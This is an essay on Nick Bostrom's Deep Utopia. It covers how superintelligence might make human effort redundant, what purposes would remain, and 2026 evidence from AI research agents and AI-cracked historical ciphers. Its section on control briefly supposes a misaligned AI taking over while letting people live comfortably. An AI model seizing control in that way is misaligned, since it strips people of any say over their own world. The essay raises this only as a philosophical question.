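# When human effort is no longer needed: purpose and control after superintelligence

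## The solved world and the question it raises

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024, has written for more than twenty years about what would happen to people if somebody built one. His *Superintelligence* (2014) covered how such a project could go wrong and did much to make AI safety a public subject. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes instead that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the resulting wealth and technology. He asks what people would then do all day and what would give their lives a point.

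Bostrom sees a difficulty in the fact that nobody would need human effort for any practical purpose. Machines would do the paid work and would be better than any person at keeping a body fit or bringing up a child. He calls this condition "post-instrumental". Whether people would also have lost control of their own lives or of the world is a separate question, which his starting assumptions largely settle.

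### Some terms

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as a mind far better than even the most gifted people at nearly everything, which covers wisdom and social skills as well as creative work in science. The definition concerns only performance, so the intellect could run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't qualify because it could only play chess. A corporation doesn't qualify either, because although it can manage things that no single employee could, it is too loosely put together to count as one intellect and performs much worse than a person in many fields. The inclusion of wisdom and social skills matters for what follows because people tend to think of these when they imagine what machines will leave to them.

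An AI is aligned if it pursues what people want or would endorse, and misaligned if it pursues something else. If a woman asks a program to get her inbox down to zero, an aligned program answers what it can, files the rest and flags the message from the hospital, while a misaligned one reaches zero by deleting everything. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. In Ginevra Davis's retelling in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, the machine turns the entire universe into a paperclip factory. This kills everyone, but an AI could be misaligned and still leave people alive.

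The definition also doesn't specify *which* people the AI should serve. An AI that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with the dictator. Bostrom treats this worry separately, as part of the governance problem. He told Spencer Greenberg on the podcast Clearer Thinking that alignment is a technical problem, to be solved by clever people who are good at mathematics and computer science. He described governance as a continuing political effort, by many people, to stop others from using even well-aligned machines for war or oppression. He added that the line between the two is a little arbitrary, because solving alignment in time may require regulation.

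The remaining distinction, an old one in philosophy, is between instrumental value, which a thing has because of what it brings about, and final value, which it has for its own sake. People brush their teeth to keep them, and hardly anyone would continue if teeth needed no care. People listen to a favourite song for its own sake. Most activities have both kinds of value. A man who grows tomatoes wants the tomatoes and may also enjoy the digging. The instrumental point of an activity is the part of the reason for doing it that comes from its results. If the man no longer needed to grow tomatoes, his only reason to dig would be the appeal of digging itself, and it is hard to know beforehand how strong that would be. Davis reports that when Bostrom examines activities people consider valuable in themselves, many turn out to have a large instrumental component.

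### Technological maturity and the solved world

Technological maturity is a state in which control over nature, including human nature, comes close to the maximum possible. According to *New Book Summary*, a digest of the book from the website To Summarise, people at this stage could have what Bostrom calls "autopotency", the ability to modify themselves and their internal states.

Physics would still impose a few limits, and others would come from the nature of what people want. Bostrom gave Greenberg the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world; the full conversation is in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*. No amount of economic growth can satisfy them both. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first needs another 20 metres, and so on without end. So a solved world does not guarantee that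 everyone has everything they want. But wanting more would no longer be a reason to work, because machines would build yachts better and more cheaply than the man with the shorter yacht could.

A solved world has reached technological maturity, governs itself well and has dealt with its practical problems. Technological maturity refers only to what a civilisation is able to do, whereas a solved world has also used that ability sensibly. Neither strictly requires superintelligence. Bostrom told Greenberg that, given unlimited time, programmers could in principle automate every task in the economy one by one without advanced AI. But he thinks it would be far easier to build one AI that learns them all, and expects that if people get there at all, they will get there that way.

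Calum Chace, reviewing the book, finds the assumption of a solved world implausible because each challenge that people met in the past revealed several new ones, and he strongly suspects that this will continue. He may be right that new problems will keep appearing, but the argument about human effort requires only that machines be better placed than people to deal with them. Bostrom's phrasing in a 2025 interview with Coda was accordingly a little looser than "solved" suggests. He expected people to reach, or at least approximate, a state in which human labour is not needed for anything.

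### Five utopias

To show how far this goes beyond older dreams of a better world, Bostrom arranges utopias in a sequence, each removing something the previous one left in place. Daniel Smith's review *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on the Times of Israel blogs, lists five utopias.

The sequence begins with better government and culture. The blueprint might be feminist, Marxist or something else, and it removes misrule and injustice. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that most utopian literature has stopped at about this stage, where goods are still scarce but the government shares them fairly, and people still fall sick and die but have good free health care.

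The next utopia is one of plenty, which removes material want. Bostrom told Greenberg that nearly every culture has had a story about a land of plenty, and that a medieval peasant who laboured from dawn to dusk would have been satisfied with continual feasting and rest. People who already have plenty to eat no longer find that enough. Davis notes that, by Bostrom's account in the opening chapter, a significant share of the world's population already lives in some version of this utopia. They still have to work to put the resources to use.

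The third utopia removes that work. Nobody has to sell their labour, although some might keep doing so for the status. As Bostrom recounts it, John Maynard Keynes anticipated this in a 1930 essay on leisure, predicting that within a century people would be four to eight times richer and would scarcely need to work. Bostrom roughly estimates that people now work perhaps a quarter less, having used most of the gain to buy more. He calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy, and most public discussion of AI and purpose considers only this kind.

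Smith uses Bill Gates to explain the fourth step. Gates does not have to work, so in effect he has lived in the third utopia for decades. But he still has to brush his teeth, and to go to the gym if he wants to be fit. In a post-instrumental utopia, his teeth would be clean without brushing, and a pill or a swarm of tiny robots would do more for his muscles than exercise does. People would no longer need to make an effort of any kind, at work or in private life. Bostrom calls this condition deep redundancy.

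After that, only human nature is still fixed, and in the fifth utopia, the "plastic" one, people can redesign that too. Someone who found idleness unbearable in the fourth utopia could have herself altered in the fifth to enjoy it.

Good government, the first item in this sequence, differs from the rest because it concerns how people live together and who decides things. Plenty, the end of work, the end of effort and malleable human nature concern what has to be done and what can be done, and machines could bring them about under almost any regime. A tyrant could use robots to grow just as much food and to abolish jobs and chores, and he might be particularly interested in redesigning his subjects. So a world can be post-instrumental without being solved, and whether it is solved depends on good government, the step Bostrom discusses least. Smith writes that Bostrom mostly neglects class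 relations and should be asked who the utopia is for.

### What the book takes for granted

*Deep Utopia* is a strange book, and its form affects how much a reader can rely on its claims. Most of its more than 500 pages are lectures that an older, fictional Bostrom gives over a week, and each chapter is named after a day. Three friends attend the lectures, argue, and discuss them afterwards at the public baths. The lectures come with handouts and assigned reading, which includes the letters of a fox who wants to improve life in the forest and the story of a space heater that inherits a fortune and gradually becomes superintelligent. A dean cuts the last lecture short before the speaker reaches the meaning of life.

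In a scholarly review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Matthew Hammerton (2024) warns that Bostrom does not organise the book around a central thesis, but tries out ideas, pursues tangents and hedges on several key questions. Bostrom agrees, and told Clearer Thinking that he designed the book more as an experience than as a thesis followed by an argument. He wanted to get readers thinking for themselves in an open-minded and benevolent spirit. Some group, perhaps inside an AI company or a government, may also one day have to decide what people actually want from the future, and he would like its members to have something to read first. "Bostrom argues" is therefore often too strong. The steps that lead to redundancy form an argument that one can test, but much of what he offers in response is closer to a list of possibilities.

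Bostrom openly acknowledges that he offers no argument about control. When Greenberg asked him what stood between the present and a good outcome, he named the alignment problem, the governance problem, and the ethical problem of how to treat digital minds that may have moral status. He said the book "just brackets all of that" to reach the question of what comes afterwards. He thinks somebody should ask that question, but that most people's effort should go into making sure there is an afterwards. Greenberg had also set the problem of control aside earlier in the conversation by proposing to assume that AI was still under human control to a reasonable degree, and Bostrom went along with it.

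This approach has a decent justification. Hammerton quotes Bostrom's comparison of his subject to a "philosophical particle accelerator", in which extreme conditions make it possible to study what human values consist of. An experimenter is entitled to hold some things fixed, but the experiment then provides no evidence about them. *Deep Utopia* therefore can't be cited to show whether people in a solved world would be in charge of it.

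Bostrom's readers disagree about who controls the world he assumes. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*, takes the book to be about people with "full eternal control" of extremely competent AI, and he thinks it quite unlikely that creatures like us would keep that control for long. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten suggests that a benevolent superintelligence might be running the world, having moved everyone into a virtual universe where they can have whatever they ask for. Both readings fit the assumption that superintelligence arrived safely and things went well, and a person's day might look much the same in either, but they differ over who could change the arrangement. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer also remarks that Bostrom barely touches on politics, where one would expect to find an answer.

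The gap matters more because people become redundant in the bad outcome as well as the good one. In the interview with Coda, the data scientist Christopher Wylie asked Bostrom whether people become redundant both in a future where superintelligence subsumes humanity and in one where technology liberates it. Bostrom answered that they do, in the sense of practical utility. He then compared the future to a Disneyland that runs without human staff but still needs children to enjoy it. The comparison is apt and a little uncomfortable, because the children are the reason for the park but have no say in how it runs.

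This raises two questions. The first is whether people who are no longer needed also lose control. In ordinary life they plainly need not, since people who retire from a business they own can still sell it. It is much less clear whether owners would keep control if their staff were far more capable than they were at everything. The second question, which arises only if people do lose control, is what difference someone alive today would then see between an aligned superintelligence and a misaligned one. Bostrom told Coda that he expects humanity either to go extinct or suffer some comparably bad fate, or to be thrown into something like utopia. If those are the only outcomes, the choice between an aligned superintelligence and a misaligned one is easy. But a misaligned AI might take over and let people live, perhaps comfortably.

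## Bostrom's argument that human effort becomes redundant

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom started with jobs when he explained the book to the podcaster Jeff Bullas in *Philosophy and AI*. If AI takes over some jobs, governments can retrain people for others or pay them unemployment insurance. Shallow redundancy is when AI takes over nearly all jobs, including writing poetry and directing films, leaving nothing to retrain for. A few jobs might survive because customers care who does them. Some buyers already pay more for a trinket made by indigenous craftspeople than for a similar one from a sweatshop, and boxing fans might still prefer to watch humans even if robots hit harder. Bostrom added priests, prostitutes and politicians to the list when he spoke to Johnathan Bi (2025) in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*.

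Bostrom doesn't find this prospect especially alarming. Retired people and children do no paid work, and nobody thinks they have failed. He told Anthony Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, that people would need a culture that "emphasises enjoyment and appreciation rather than usefulness and efficiency", and that creating one would mean starting again with the school curriculum. People who had grown up in such a culture could fill their days with hobbies, exercise and their families.

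Deep redundancy means that hobbies, exercise and family life lose their practical use as well. A retired grandmother who minds her grandchildren three days a week is redundant in the shallow sense, because no employer wants her, but her family could hardly manage without her. She would become deeply redundant if the family acquired a machine that looked after the children better than she does. The same could happen between friends. In *The path to utopia*, Greenberg (2024) mentioned a friend who still preferred him to an AI when she wanted to talk about her problems, but who couldn't say the same of all her friends. He wondered whether she would still prefer him the following year.

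Bostrom replied that if AI became a better companion than people are, people would lose one more way of being useful to each other. In the same conversation, he compared everyday necessities, such as paying rent and brushing teeth, to the hard shell that holds an insect's soft parts together. Every person so far has lived with some of these necessities, so nobody knows what life would be like without them.

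### The argument in steps

Set out in premises, Bostrom's reasoning comes to this:

1. Machines can bring about any result that a person's effort would, at least as well and at almost no cost.
2. Effort has an instrumental point only if it improves on the available alternative.
3. So human effort has no instrumental point.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The machine only has to be as good as the person, because effort takes time and trouble and adds nothing when an equally good result is almost free. But people need access to the machine. Somebody who can't afford one, or whose government withholds them, has as much reason to work as people do now. Bostrom can assume that everyone has access because he is describing a solved world.

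Premise 1 concerns only results that one can describe without saying who produced them, such as clean teeth or a tidy garden. A grandson's visit to his grandmother is not such a result, and Bostrom accepts that there may be tasks only a particular person can do. The argument also doesn't apply to anything people do purely for its own sake.

Bostrom's premises would support a stronger conclusion than the one he states. He told Bullas that one could go through the activities that fill people's lives "almost like a case study" and look for a shortcut to the same outcome, which he thinks would exist in a large majority of cases. The shortcut would put a "little question mark" above the activity. People could still do it, but working for something they could get by pressing a button might seem pointless.

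Bostrom had applied much the same reasoning to his own career. He told Bi that it struck him in his late teens that philosophy has a deadline, because superintelligent machines or humans with enhanced minds will eventually do it far better. He decided to concentrate on questions where it might matter whether people have the answer now or in a few hundred years.

### Shopping, exercise, learning and parenting

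People shop to own things that suit them. If a woman wanted a lamp, a machine with information about her taste, flat and budget could pick one she would like better than any she would have found herself, and deliver it by evening, though predicting her choices raises its own difficulties. She might well still go shopping to spend time with a friend and enjoy rummaging through second-hand furniture. But part of the thrill of finding a bargain comes from saving money, and that part would disappear in a world of plenty.

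People exercise for health, strength and looks, and the pill or the tiny robots would provide all three. A runner may answer that she runs because she enjoys it. To answer this, Bostrom gave Bullas the example of a mountain walk. The climb is strenuous and the walker's feet hurt, but at the top he looks out to the horizon and feels a jolt of joy. If he climbed *only* for the joy, then joy is one more result that a drug or direct brain stimulation could supply, without side effects or addiction.

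So the argument can still apply to things people do for fun, depending largely on what the person wants. A runner who wants the good mood could take the drug instead and lose nothing she cared about. One who wants to be out running, and is glad that it feels good, wouldn't get what she wants from the drug. Most runners have probably never had to find out which kind they are, since running has been the only way to get the mood.

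Bostrom's example for learning is someone who would like to understand mathematics but never got round to it at school. The knowledge might be installed directly, perhaps by tiny robots that enter the cortex and adjust the connections between brain cells. As Bostrom explained to Bi, a machine would first have to read the present state of the synapses, of which there may be trillions. It would then have to interpret what they encode and work out how to add the mathematics without damaging what is already there or changing the person's character too much. Finally, it would have to make all the changes physically. Bostrom thinks this would take a mature superintelligence, and that until one exists, the best way to learn is still by reading, thinking and talking. Premise 1 may therefore become true of shopping long before it becomes true of learning.

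Once the shortcut exists, the remaining reason to work things out is the experience of doing so. Bostrom suggested to Bi that people with very long lives might not want all the answers at once. They could save some mysteries for special occasions, like champagne from a year with few bottles left. In suggesting this, Bostrom concedes that the learner's effort no longer has a practical use. Someone who saves a theorem for her two-hundredth birthday could have the proof at any time, but she looks forward to working it out herself.

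Bostrom's conclusion is most uncomfortable when applied to parenting, which at first seems the safest of the four activities. The main purpose of parenting is for the child to do well. In a passage that Cuthbertson quotes, Bostrom writes that a superintelligent AI could build "a perfect parent substitute", and that you might then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". Arena Magazine describes an AI nanny who is "flawed in all the right ways", so it would not help to reply that children need to see adults make mistakes.

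Bostrom told Bi that there would be value in continuing a parent's existing relationship with their child even if someone could teleport in a robotic surrogate that did everything better. He thinks this might hold even if the surrogate looked exactly like the parent and nobody noticed the swap, because people who care about truth in their relationships care about who is really there. This is a reason for parents to stay in the child's life, but it isn't obviously a reason to change nappies or teach fractions themselves. A parent might leave both tasks to the machine and still read the bedtime story.

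Parenting also differs from the other activities because refusing the technology can harm someone else. The runner who refuses the pill spends her own time and gets sore knees, but if Bostrom is right about the nanny, a father who refuses it leaves his child worse off.

Hammerton expects many readers to wonder why they should care about this now, since so much of it depends on futuristic technology. That seems fair for brain editing. But the machine that chooses lamps is much closer to what people already have, and companionship, as Greenberg's friend found, needs almost no new technology.

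### Could people still add something?

*If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, from The Economist, describes one of Bostrom's scenarios as AI that can do all economically valuable work at near-zero cost. The near-zero cost matters as much as the range of work, because even if machines were better than people at every task, people could still have useful work to do. This is due to comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817 when he explained why countries trade.

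In a hypothetical village, one robot and one person, Anna, each work eight hours a day. The village needs 24 meals a day and has an endless supply of broken bicycles. The robot can cook eight meals or repair five bicycles in an hour. Anna can cook two meals in an hour or repair one bicycle in four hours, so she is four times slower than the robot at cooking and twenty times slower at repairs. If she cooks all day, she makes 16 meals, which saves the robot two hours of cooking.

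| Who does what | Meals | Bicycles repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone: 3 hours cooking, 5 hours repairing | 24 | 25 |
| Robot: 1 hour cooking, 7 hours repairing. Anna: 8 hours cooking | 24 | 35 |

The village gets the same dinner and ten more working bicycles. If Anna had spent the day on repairs, she would have fixed two. She may gain too. Before the robot came, an hour of her time was worth a quarter of a bicycle repair. Now an hour of her cooking frees the robot for fifteen minutes, long enough to repair one and a quarter bicycles. So a machine that outdoes someone at everything can still make that person richer. Bostrom notes that automating most but not all human work could push wages up or down.

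Anna is useful because the village's only robot has few hours to spare. A full day of her cooking replaces two robot-hours, so nobody would pay more for it than two robot-hours cost. If a robot-hour costs $50, she can earn up to $100 a day. If her food, rent and other upkeep cost $40 a day, she can live on her wages as long as a robot-hour costs at least $20. But factories can build more robots, which lowers the price. At $1 an hour, her day's cooking is worth $2. An employer who had to cover her $40 upkeep would get 16 meals from her, when the same money would pay for 40 robot-hours, enough to cook 320 meals.

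Ricardo's reasoning still holds. Anna remains relatively better at cooking, and if she cooks, the village has 16 more meals than it otherwise would. But his theory doesn't guarantee that she can live on what she adds. Draught horses were in much the same position in the twentieth century. A horse could still pull a plough, but a farmer got far more ploughing done by spending the money on a tractor and fuel instead of oats.

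The example establishes the claim for wages, and so for shallow redundancy. It doesn't fully establish it for private life, where nobody has to earn their keep. If Anna lives on an allowance, her upkeep is covered whether or not she cooks, and her cooking still saves $2 worth of robot time. Washing her own cup saves a few seconds of it. So her effort keeps some instrumental point as long as machines cost anything, but as the price falls, that point becomes too small to motivate anyone. Since Premise 1 puts the cost at "almost" nothing, the conclusion should strictly be that effort has almost no instrumental point.

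Even that may overstate the value of human work, because the village example assumes that Anna's work and the robot's are separate and that her help causes no trouble. In a real kitchen, she would take up limited space, and someone would have to deal with the pans she burnt. When two parties work on the same decision, the weaker one may add nothing, even if it works for free. Bostrom gave Bullas the example of chess. For roughly ten years after computers overtook people, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat any computer playing alone. Then the programs became so much stronger that it was better to leave every move to them. He expects work with general AI to follow the same pattern, with people and AI doing best together for a period, until the human partner has nothing to contribute.

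### Is optional effort pointless?

Premise 2, that effort has an instrumental point only if it improves on the available alternative, is false if taken literally, though it looks like common sense. Suppose two roads lead to a town, equally long and equally pleasant. Neither walk improves on the other, so by premise 2 neither has an instrumental point, although either would get the walker to town. She has a good reason to take the left road, because she wants to get to town, even though she has no reason to prefer it to the right one.

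A more careful version would be that people have an instrumental reason to make an effort *rather than* use an alternative only if the effort does better on balance. The argument then shows that people in a post-instrumental world have no practical reason to do things themselves instead of leaving them to machines. This conclusion is still striking, and close to what Bostrom says about the button. But it doesn't follow that their effort would achieve nothing, since a man who cooks for his friends instead of letting a robot do it still feeds them.

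A rescue shows the difference more clearly. A child falls into a canal near two strong swimmers, and one of them dives in and brings the child out. If she had stayed on the bank, the other would have rescued the child just as quickly, so measured against what would otherwise have happened, she made no difference. Yet it would be absurd to deny that she saved the child. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

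The man who cooks when a robot could do it is like the swimmer who saves a child when someone else on the bank could have. The comparison is less flattering if the robot cooks much better than he does. Suppose the other person on the bank had been a lifeguard with a boat already in the water, and the swimmer had dived in anyway and taken twice as long. She would still have saved the child, but people would question her decision. Effort that does as well as the alternative is optional and harmless, but it starts to look selfish when it does much worse and someone else suffers for it. This is the problem with DIY parenting, whereas an overcooked dinner among friends is much easier to forgive.

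The Astral Codex Ten review of Bostrom's book considers someone who climbs Everest although he could have taken a helicopter or, in a solved world, asked a machine to teleport him to the summit. The helicopter doesn't spoil the climb, because everyone knows that using it would be cheating. The climber wants to have *climbed* the mountain, and a helicopter can't give him that. It would be an alternative only for someone who wanted to be at the top for another reason, such as repairing a weather station.

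A swimmer who dives in to save a drowning child wants the child out of the water, and it would be monstrous of her to hold back another rescuer so that she could do it herself. Better machines can therefore take away her practical reason to dive in, but they don't change the reason of a climber who wants to do the climbing.

A rough way to sort other activities is to imagine finding them already done. A woman may be pleased to come home to a clean kitchen but annoyed to open the newspaper and find that her husband has filled in the crossword. Many activities fall in between, and people may not know how they would react until it happens.

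### How far this had gone by late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some of the most detailed figures relevant to premise 1. It covers the company's own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In October 2026, the agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied widely by type of task. It was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for those that involved writing the code that serves finished models. Efosa Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

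The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably because they thought the agents had a chance, and not a share of all research. The help was not close to free, either. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $50,000 in a working month, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. So even in this company, premise 1 fails on both quality and cost. OpenAI is roughly where the village was when it had one expensive robot, with people and machines each doing what they are relatively better at. It is uncertain how long this division of work will last, but the success rate doubled in seven months.

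These figures concern paid work. The closest thing to a test of deep redundancy came the same autumn, among people who decode historical ciphers, many of them for fun. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), begins with an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals that gave the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. It had gone unread for more than two hundred years until Carter Church, an AI engineer, solved it in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He said he had needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

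Tomokiyo was excited to see the old problems solved but had "mixed feelings" because AI seemed to have solved them so easily. Another code-breaker told him, "I feel useless." Tomokiyo's reaction is what one would expect from someone who wanted to read the letters and also enjoyed deciphering them.

A hobbyist who refuses to use AI can still work through a cipher without looking at the published solution. But part of the satisfaction lay in being the first to solve it, which may be what he most enjoyed, and he loses that chance once someone else solves it with AI. The climber can ignore the helicopter more easily, because a helicopter that lands on a summit leaves the first ascent open to climbers.

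Church felt, with some justification, "an unbelievable sense of satisfaction and excitement" when he saw the result. The letter had been sitting in an online archive because, he said, historians have more important problems to solve. Someone had to choose it, spend a few evenings on it and ask Tomokiyo to check the answer. AI made the code-breaking easy, but the letter might have stayed unread without Church or someone like him, because for now a person often still has to set a machine to a task it can do.

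Some historians have found that AI gives them more to do. At Notre Dame in Paris, researchers trained a system to transcribe 14,600 Latin pages from the cathedral's medieval archives, and it recognises between 88% and 94% of the characters. Julie Claustre, who leads the project, told AFP that the job would take several decades by hand. She also welcomed the transcripts as a means of researching questions that nobody could pursue before, such as those about the building work or the care of abandoned children.

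Tomokiyo's list also still has a few problems on it. He told AFP that some tough problems could stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help AI work them out, so people who want to be the first to solve something could start with those.

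## What purposes would remain and what would be lost

"Purpose" here means a reason to strive because something worthwhile depends on the effort. A nurse on a night ward has a purpose because her patients' recovery depends on how well she works. Bostrom similarly described purpose to Greenberg as something worthwhile that takes effort over time and perhaps draws on several of a person's abilities. A crossword doesn't provide this kind of purpose because little depends on solving it, and neither does a pension, which is worthwhile but doesn't require the pensioner to strive.

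If a machine could look after the ward at least as well, the nurse would lose her purpose even if she kept coming in. But Bostrom's argument covers only results that one can describe without saying who produced them, so purpose can survive where people care who does something, as they often already do. They could also arrange to care, to give each other something to strive for, but the value of such a purpose is less clear.

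### Good things that nobody has to strive for

In his blog post *The Trouble with Instrumentalism* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher argues that people shouldn't worry much about how to justify their existence, which the Trap Door Spiders, a New York dining club, asked its dinner guests to do. If every activity got its value from some further goal, that goal would need another behind it, and so on. People look for an ultimate purpose to give the whole chain its value, but they can question the value of any candidate, even God's plan for them. Danaher prefers Iddo Landau's view that a life containing enough valuable things needs no overall goal. A good film or a game of tennis, for example, is worth the time without leading to anything else.

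A solved world could offer plenty of things that have value without purpose. The Independent reports that Bostrom sets up "five rings of defence" against futility, including pleasure, the texture of experience and activity done for its own sake.

Bostrom thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly because they picture an addict on a flea-infested mattress. He told Greenberg that pleasure is intellectually uninteresting but might be the most important item. He uses "texture" for what the pleasure is about, such as a beautiful object or a truth someone has understood. He pointed out that in some traditional ideas of heaven, the blessed feel love and happiness because they are contemplating God.

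Activity for its own sake can be very modest. Bostrom suspects that a reader might exhaust Shakespeare after some decades of study, but he sees no such problem with drinking tea. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he suggests that the 162,330th cup, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be as valuable as one drunk a century earlier. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character named Peer has rewired himself to delight in carving chair legs and has carved hundreds of thousands of them. Bostrom is less comfortable with this life, which is boring even though Peer never feels bored.

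Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concludes that the real worry is whether people's sense of meaning would be correct, rather than whether they would have one, since technology could supply the feeling. Bostrom's remaining defences (social and cultural ties, and artificial purpose) are attempts to find things that really would depend on people.

### Tasks that still call for a person

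Some people want whoever helps them to be conscious. Greenberg said that talking to an AI without inner experiences would lose much of its meaning for him. If a lonely man feels the same, he has a need that an unconscious machine can't meet, and he didn't invent it to give his friends something to do. But this need requires a human only as long as machines aren't conscious, and Bostrom thinks that some digital companions may be. He also suspects that people who talked to machines every day would eventually stop asking whether they were conscious.

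A parishioner who wants a *human* priest would not accept a conscious machine either. His preference is also real, in that nobody invented it to give priests work, but it could fade. Bostrom wonders whether preferring time with real people is a generational hang-up that children who grow up with artificial companions won't share.

Promises and personal gifts depend on one particular person. In Greenberg's example, a best man has an AI write his wedding speech and puts no thought into it. The couple may be disappointed even if the speech is very good, because they wanted to know what *he* would say about them. The Independent mentions a handmade gift that expresses the maker's feeling for the recipient. The need for that particular person comes from the friendship and would exist in any world. It is also limited, since the best man could have a machine tidy up his jokes without disappointing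 anyone.

Alexander suggests honouring the dead as a purpose for people who aren't religious. A hard-working grandmother may have wanted her descendants to remember her. She didn't make that wish to give them something to do, and only they can fulfil it. People have long disputed whether anything can still go well or badly for the dead, and someone who thinks it can't will say that the family remembers her for the family's sake. On either view, a robot that laid flowers on her grave every Sunday would not be a substitute for her family remembering her.

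Ritual works similarly. Bostrom argues that building robots to perform a tradition wouldn't count as continuing it, and Alexander agrees that a machine can't fast for someone on Yom Kippur. With ritual, it is harder to tell whether the need for human effort is real or somebody created it. Some rituals may well have begun as a way to give a community something to do together. But a woman who keeps the fast because her family has kept it for centuries didn't invent it to keep herself busy.

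Alexander worries that religion would not survive an increase in intelligence. People with enormously enhanced minds might work out which religion, if any, is true. If none is, they would have nothing to worship. If one is, and they know exactly what each act of worship achieves, going to church might become like doing one's taxes. He also asks how people could pray when they have no unmet needs, or atone when they could edit the sinfulness out of their minds.

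These objections count against faith and mystery more than against purpose. Paying taxes is dull, but something depends on it, and if God were known to want people in church on Sunday, they would have a better reason to go than most people have now. They could still pray to give thanks. If no religion is true, the case for purpose is weaker, though not hopeless, since many Jews who don't believe in God still hold a Passover meal.

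Bostrom groups such reasons under "quiet values" and compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day but can't be seen until the sun goes down. At present, injustice and pain rightly take most of people's attention. Once those are dealt with, he thinks, it would make sense to care more about upholding traditions, honouring ancestors and shaping one's life as if it were a work of art. He may be right that people would notice these reasons more, but the reasons might not give everyone enough to do. A devout woman with six children and many friends might be as busy as she is now, while a bachelor without a religion might rarely have anything of this kind to do.

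### Games and artificial purpose

People who run out of purposes can make some up, as they do when they play games. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his fuller account, players pursue a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, and they accept rules that forbid the most efficient means because those rules make the activity possible. Golfers, for example, try to get a ball into a hole, but they don't carry it there and drop it in, because that wouldn't be playing golf.

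Bostrom also uses golf to explain artificial purpose, a goal that people set up to have something to strive for. In a solved world, the goal would have to include a limit on the means they may use, because otherwise a machine could reach it for them. Machine help is then useless to the player, as the helicopter is to the climber, but the limit doesn't make anything outside the game depend on whether the ball goes in.

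Suits saw the difficulty long before Bostrom. His book describes a utopia where machines meet every need. The Grasshopper of the title argues that people there could only play games, even if some looked just like carpentry or science. He predicts that many people would find such lives hardly worth living once they realised they were playing games.

Bostrom gives a game real stakes by bringing in a second person. In Alexander's more vivid version, Ada vows to be sad unless Ben climbs Everest, and has her brain altered so that she can't cheer up until he does. Ben cares about Ada, and her happiness now depends on his effort, because sending a robot or arriving by helicopter won't help her. This gives Ben a purpose, and Ada also has one, because she is providing his.

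Alexander finds this gimmicky, and Bostrom admitted to Greenberg that his own version, with two people called A and B, was "a little bit hokey". The vow gives Ben a real reason to climb, since Ada will be miserable if he stays at home, but it seems gimmicky because she created the misery so that he could relieve it. Ben might reasonably tell Ada that he would rather she had not made the vow, just as firemen called to a real fire would wish that a farmer had not set his barn alight to give them something to do.

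A girl who wants her father to come to her school play also makes her happiness depend on what he does, but nobody would call that a gimmick, since she wants him there because he is her father. Bostrom thinks subtler cases like this are common. Alexander suggests the World Cup might come close, because a whole community cares how its team does, and not in order to keep the players occupied.

So a purpose seems worth less when someone created the need behind it merely to give people a purpose. But people can adopt a goal to fill a gap in their lives and later pursue it sincerely. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) describes Kate, a teenager who wants a career but doesn't know which. She chooses surgery, partly because she needs to choose something, and gradually comes to care about it for its own sake. Schmidtz thinks people need such goals most when survival becomes too easy to keep them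 busy.

Kate's story is a good answer to the claim that artificial purposes are insincere. A man who takes up the cello to fill four hundred years may come to love it as much as anyone ever has. But Kate's patients needed a surgeon, whatever led her to become one. In a solved world they would go to a machine instead, and nobody would be better off because she operated, however devoted she was.

Alexander's favourite idea in Bostrom's book is one that Bostrom mentions almost in passing, a zone where utopia doesn't apply. No machine would rescue anyone there, so a climber who fell into a crevasse would have to get out or die. Some climbers may want this because they feel that Everest doesn't count unless they could die on it. Alexander immediately asks what should happen if the climber lies at the bottom shouting that she regrets her choice. Without a safe word, someone would have to listen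 to her die, but with one, she would know throughout the climb that she could call for help.

The zone restores purpose, since the climber's life would depend on how well she climbs. But it does this by withholding freely available help, so it repeats the burning barn case with higher stakes. The climber may be entitled to risk her own life. Alexander's further suggestion, a farming village where people go hungry if the corn fails, would be much harder to defend if any children lived there.

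He also imagines someone who enters a simulation, forgets utopia and lives as Napoleon for a century. This Napoleon would believe that the fate of France depended on him. He would be wrong if the simulated soldiers felt nothing. If they did feel something, whoever built the simulation would bear serious moral responsibility for what they suffered.

### Sport, chess and Go

Games might also fail because their results would become too predictable. Alexander argues that sport is exciting because people don't fully understand what makes someone good at it. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training plan exactly what she would lift in two years, the contest would only test who followed the plan most faithfully. A lifter could lose the gold medal because she missed one session for her mother's funeral. Team games would be harder to predict, though a model might still give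 the Red Sox a 78.6% chance of winning. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest would win by buying the best one.

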